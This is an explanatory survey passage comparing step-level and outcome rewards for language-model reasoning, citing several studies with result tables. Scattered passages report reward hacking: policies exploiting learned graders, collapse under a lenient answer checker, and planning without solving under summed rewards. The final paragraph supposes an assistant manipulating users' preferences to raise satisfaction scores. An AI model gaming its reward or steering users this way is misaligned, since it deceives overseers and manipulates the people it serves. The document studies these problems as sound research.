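*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) made the first thorough comparison, using school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter language model. One version of the model learned to imitate human-written solutions, which serve as step labels. Another learned from outcome rewards through STaR, a method that trains a model on its own successful attempts. This second version started with five worked examples in its prompt and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem.

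At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer was either the most common one or the one that a grader rated highest overall. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of right answers whose solution contains a wrong step, according to human raters.

| Training | Choice among the 96 solutions | Final-answer error | Trace error |
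|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Step labels | majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome rewards | grader trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Step labels | grader trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step labels | grader trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Step labels barely improved the final answers, though they require people to write hundreds of tokens per question, compared with one to four for a final answer. They seem to have improved the reasoning more. The estimates of trace error, the rate of mistakes in the reasoning, are rough because raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. When the models used majority voting, trace error was 7.9% with outcome rewards and 4.8% with step labels if both raters had to find a mistake. If one rater was enough, the rates were 31.7% and 18.0%.

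This experiment compares step labels with outcome rewards, which neither group of theorems does. It also largely avoids the exploration problem. Before training, the prompted model solved about 22% of the problems in a single attempt, so 96 attempts at a typical problem would include many successes.

The outcome-trained grader predicted, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Unexpectedly, its predictions agreed more often with human step labels (85%) than with outcome labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally.

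### Choosing among finished solutions

About six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels. The researchers paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, most of which looked convincing but reached a wrong answer. They then trained a grader built from GPT-4 on these labels. Given 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems, it picked one with the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 newer exam questions with 100 solutions each, the grader trained on step labels scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a grader trained on outcomes and 61.3% for majority voting.

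These two graders had trained on different solutions, so the gap could partly reflect the data. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller graders on identical solutions, with the large step-trained grader standing in for the human labellers. They compared three kinds of label:

| Label | What the small grader learns about a solution |
|---|---|
| Steps, from the large grader | which steps are right, up to the first mistake |
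| Outcome, from the large grader | whether every step is right |
| Outcome, from an answer check | whether the final answer is right |

The step labels worked best at every data size, from one solution per problem to 200. Outcome labels from the large grader worked noticeably better than answer checks, which accept solutions that reach the right answer through wrong steps.

Lightman and colleagues say it is unclear which outcome baseline is fair. Checking answers is closer to what people usually mean by outcome supervision, but its main weakness is that it accepts faulty solutions, and they think their dataset exaggerates this problem. They prefer the large grader's outcome labels but invite readers to decide for themselves.

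The large grader's outcome labels isolate the value of knowing where a mistake is, because they agree with the step labels on whether there is one. But a developer who has only final answers cannot produce them, because the grader was itself trained on human step labels. For that developer, the relevant gap is the larger one, between step labels and labels based on final answers.

The large grader's outcome label follows Ren and Xie's all-success rule, which counts a solution as correct only if every step is correct. Jia and colleagues' equivalence requires the outcome to be a sum over steps, so the advantage of step labels here does not contradict it. For a wrong solution with 16 steps, the location of the first mistake provides up to four bits of information that the outcome label leaves out.

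Lightman and colleagues found a larger advantage for step feedback than Uesato and colleagues did, and they think the amount of step feedback explains the difference. Uesato and colleagues trained their step grader with human labels for only 1,560 solutions. In Lightman and colleagues' own results, a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels.

These experiments did not train the model that wrote the solutions, and ranking finished solutions is easier for a grader than guiding training. Picking the best of 1,860 solutions can make any solution at most 1,860 times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so it can push a policy much further towards whatever the grader overrates. Even ranking showed a little of this effect on the easiest problems, where the outcome-trained grader did slightly worse as the number of solutions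 grew, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that it rates highly.

### Outcome rewards at scale

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that outcome rewards could train a strong reasoning model without a step grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which started from a pre-trained language model with 671 billion parameters and had no further training on worked solutions. It wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded each attempt for giving a correct answer or code that passed its tests, and also for using the required format.

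The training algorithm, GRPO, compares attempts at the same question. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})},$$

which applies to every token in it. Leaving out the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. A wrong step in a successful attempt becomes more likely along with the rest. If all 16 attempts fail, there is nothing to learn from the question.

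Accuracy on AIME 2024, a competition for strong American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts. Majority voting raised it to 86.7%. The attempts also grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches, although the reward did not measure either.

DeepSeek had also tried step graders, and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. It found steps hard to define in general reasoning and hard to judge, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels did not scale. It also says that a policy inevitably learns to exploit a learned step grader, and that retraining the grader takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek gives no figures for these trials and says these failures do not prove that the approach cannot work. It did find step graders useful for ranking finished solutions, as Lightman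 and colleagues had.

The objection that models can exploit learned graders of steps applies equally to learned graders of outcomes, and DeepSeek avoided both for reasoning tasks. Its experience is therefore better evidence for using rewards that a program can check than for rewarding outcomes instead of steps.

R1-Zero's success fits the theory on starting models. If the starting model solves a question 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts will succeed about 93% of the time. A policy that produced only those successful solutions, in the same proportions, would have a trajectory coverage of just 6.4. DeepSeek also says that the pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and therefore many examples of written reasoning. R1-Zero had in effect received step labels before its first reward, so its results don't show whether outcome rewards could teach this kind of reasoning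 to a network that had never been trained on written solutions.

Model size alone doesn't determine whether outcome rewards work. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters consistently failed to make meaningful progress on AIME. But another 7-billion-parameter model, specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% with outcome rewards, compared with 7.9% for its standard instruction-tuned version.

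The same report compares outcome rewards with step labels. DeepSeek trained one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on outcome rewards for over 10,000 updates. It trained another to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a successor to R1-Zero, using a dataset of 800,000 samples.

| Test | Outcome rewards | Imitating R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 91.6% | 94.3% |
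| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Worked solutions were much more effective here, but they came from a far larger model that had been trained partly on outcome rewards. As in Wies and colleagues' theorem, the student benefits from a teacher that can already apply the method, and the comparison leaves out the resources used to train the teacher.

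### Step rewards during training

Whether a step grader works in training can depend on how the algorithm combines its scores. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained three Qwen models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with step rewards, outcome rewards or both. Their step grader was trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. When the algorithm added up the step scores, as is usual in reinforcement learning, training collapsed at the start. When it used the lowest step score, models trained with step rewards performed as well as those trained with outcome rewards after about 30% as many updates.

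Suppose an attempt opens with three steps that only plan the solution, each scoring +1, and then makes a mistake that scores −1. The scores from the first step onwards add up to +2, and extra planning steps would raise that sum. Training on the sum therefore makes the planning more likely and the faulty step less likely, so the model can learn to plan without solving anything, as Cheng and colleagues observed. If training uses the minimum score instead, every step up to the mistake gets −1, however many planning steps come first, so training discourages them all.

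The best model in these experiments came from adding a 10% share of outcome rewards to the step rewards. It averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. Models could also exploit outcome rewards. When the answer checker accepted long, repetitive attempts, training could collapse within five updates.

This is one of the most direct comparisons of the two rewards, because the starting models were the same. Setlur and colleagues had also found faster learning with their advantage-based graders. But although step rewards reduced the number of updates, Cheng and colleagues' grader needed a large set of human step labels before training began, so the result doesn't show that step rewards reduce the total feedback a developer has to collect. It also doesn't test Jia and colleagues' theorem, which is about the best possible use of a fixed set of attempts. If training collapses with summed scores,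 the particular algorithm may just be using a flawed grader badly.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes step rewards based on a language model's judgements, on matching intermediate values and on the model's uncertainty, with several ways of dividing the text into steps. None helped at any of three model sizes or on either of two datasets. Plausible rewards for linear algebra and for logical inference also looked very different, which supports DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define in general.

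In their published accounts, developers mostly favour outcome rewards where a program can check the answer. Cheng and colleagues name Kimi k1.5 and R1-Zero as strong models trained this way. For the released version of R1, DeepSeek also used worked examples, as well as learned graders for helpfulness and safety. It used those graders only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates, because the model could learn to exploit them if it trained with them for longer.

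Researchers have also proposed many methods that combine feedback on steps with feedback on outcomes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for code that rewards the reasoning only if the program passes its tests, and another that uses step scores to distinguish between attempts that reach the right answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that such combinations are hard to calibrate and can give conflicting signals.

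### Tool use

A model that uses tools gets new information between steps, such as search results or the output of a program. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) compared a grader trained on step labels with one trained on outcome labels, using 485 tasks that require chains of tool calls. GPT-4o supplied the training labels. Each grader chose among 30 attempts at each task by an 8-billion-parameter model. The step-trained grader chose a correct attempt 42.65% of the time, compared with 23.89% for the outcome-trained grader. When the attempts came from a version of the model trained on corrected examples, the step-trained grader reached 60.25%, about 11 percentage points above the outcome-trained one.

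That advantage depended on how Nath and colleagues turned the step scores into one score for the whole attempt:

| Score for the attempt | Accuracy of the chosen attempt |
|---|---|
| Highest step score | 60.25% |
| Average step score | 25.74% |
| Lowest step score | 23.68% |
| Product of step scores | 23.06% |

The step-trained grader would have done far worse than the outcome-trained one with any rule for combining step scores except taking the highest. In Lightman and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, multiplying the step scores and taking the lowest gave almost the same accuracy, 78.2% and 77.6%.

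Nath and colleagues explain that the lowest and average scores penalise attempts that make a mistake and then recover. The highest score usually comes from a late step, which is a better sign of eventual success. But a grader used this way ignores every mistake, so it comes closer to predicting the outcome than to checking the steps. Nath and colleagues also compared the four rules on the benchmark itself, which may make the best one look better than it would elsewhere.

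This experiment again ranks finished attempts and leaves training for later work. *LeTS* (2025) gives a reason to use step rewards when training models to search. An outcome reward does not penalize unnecessary searches in a successful attempt or credit useful ones in a failed attempt.

### A grader that learns to check steps from outcomes

The grader that Uesato and colleagues trained on outcomes had partly learned to recognise correct steps. The effect is much stronger in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026), where the grader writes out a check of each step but is rewarded only for predicting the outcome.

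Training on 3,200 outcome labels raised the model's ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 77.7. The version built for longer reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. When the model had to give its verdicts without writing a check first, training raised its score by only 0.7 points, from a starting score of 47.5.

Better problem-solving does not explain the gain. When the model that scored 63.8 on ProcessBench was trained to solve mathematics problems instead of grading solutions, its accuracy on a recent AIME rose from 53.3% to 55.8%, but its ProcessBench score fell to 62.8. The version trained as a grader stayed at 53.3% on AIME. In a separate check of 60 solutions, two annotators with PhD-level training found that this grader correctly located the first mistake in 47 and also explained it correctly in 38 of those.

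The paper's theorem gives a condition for outcome feedback to carry information about steps. Let $Z$ be the written check, $Y$ the true validity of the steps, $D$ the true outcome and $R$ what the model represents before it writes the check. If the outcome prediction is wrong with probability $P_e$, then

$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R).$$

The left side is the information the check adds about the steps. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the outcome before the check, $H_b(P_e)$ is a penalty for wrong predictions, and $H(D \mid Y,R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the validity of every step is known. If both outcomes are equally likely before the check, the validity of the steps determines the outcome, and 10% of predictions are wrong, then the check must add at least $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits of information about the steps.

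A right-or-wrong outcome has at most one bit of uncertainty, so the bound cannot exceed one bit. Finding the first mistake in a ten-step solution, or confirming that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The theorem therefore allows a grader to learn that a solution contains a mistake without learning where it is.

Something like this happened with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose outcome predictions improved quickly while its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept both gains. The method seems to need a model that can already write a reasonable check, which outcome rewards can then improve. The 3,200 right-or-wrong labels support this reading, since they contain at most 400 bytes of information, far too little to teach a model mathematics.

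The effect was weaker for agents that use tools. Accuracy at finding the first mistake rose from 43.7% to 49.1% for the best of three models, and the other two gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. An agent can fail by omitting a necessary action, even if none of its recorded steps was wrong, so the steps determine the outcome less closely than in mathematics.

Better checking also did little to improve how models choose answers. When the longer-reasoning model chose among eight solutions, training raised its accuracy only from 72.8% to 73.3%. The experiments do not use the grader to train a policy, so they do not show whether its step judgements would stay accurate if a policy learned to exploit them.

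### Right answers from invalid steps

A reward for the right answer also rewards any invalid solution that reaches it. This problem is separate from slow learning, because more attempts make a policy better at earning its reward, but if the reward ignores validity, even a policy that earns the maximum reward may write invalid steps. In the parity puzzle, for example, "even, odd, odd" earns the full outcome reward despite its two mistakes.

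Jia and colleagues' theorem does not solve this problem. When the outcome is a score for the final answer, the earlier steps add nothing to the total, so the theorem guarantees only good final answers.

When Uesato and colleagues added outcome rewards to the model that had learned from human solutions, its final-answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%. Its trace error did not change significantly, going from 11.4% to 12.1%, so there was no sign that its reasoning had improved. They also used the outcome-trained grader's scores to train the model that had seen only five examples. Its trace error was then 5.5%, compared with 12.4% when it was trained directly on final answers. The grader had learned to track the steps, so its scores rewarded correct steps as well as correct answers.

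Some of these errors are mild. In one example, a man changes his face mask twice on each of three daily trips, and the problem asks how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly calculates 6 a day and 12 in total, but writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". This wording is nonsense, which would still matter to a student trying to learn from the solution.

R1-Zero had a similar readability problem because it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

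Uesato and colleagues expect mathematics to be a favourable case for outcome rewards, since invalid steps usually lead to wrong answers. In other settings, a bad step can improve the measured outcome. An assistant rewarded for users' reported satisfaction might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action itself, the later rise in satisfaction does not increase the assistant's reward. But they have to understand the action well enough to judge it. The reasoning a model writes down may also not match the computation that produces its answer.
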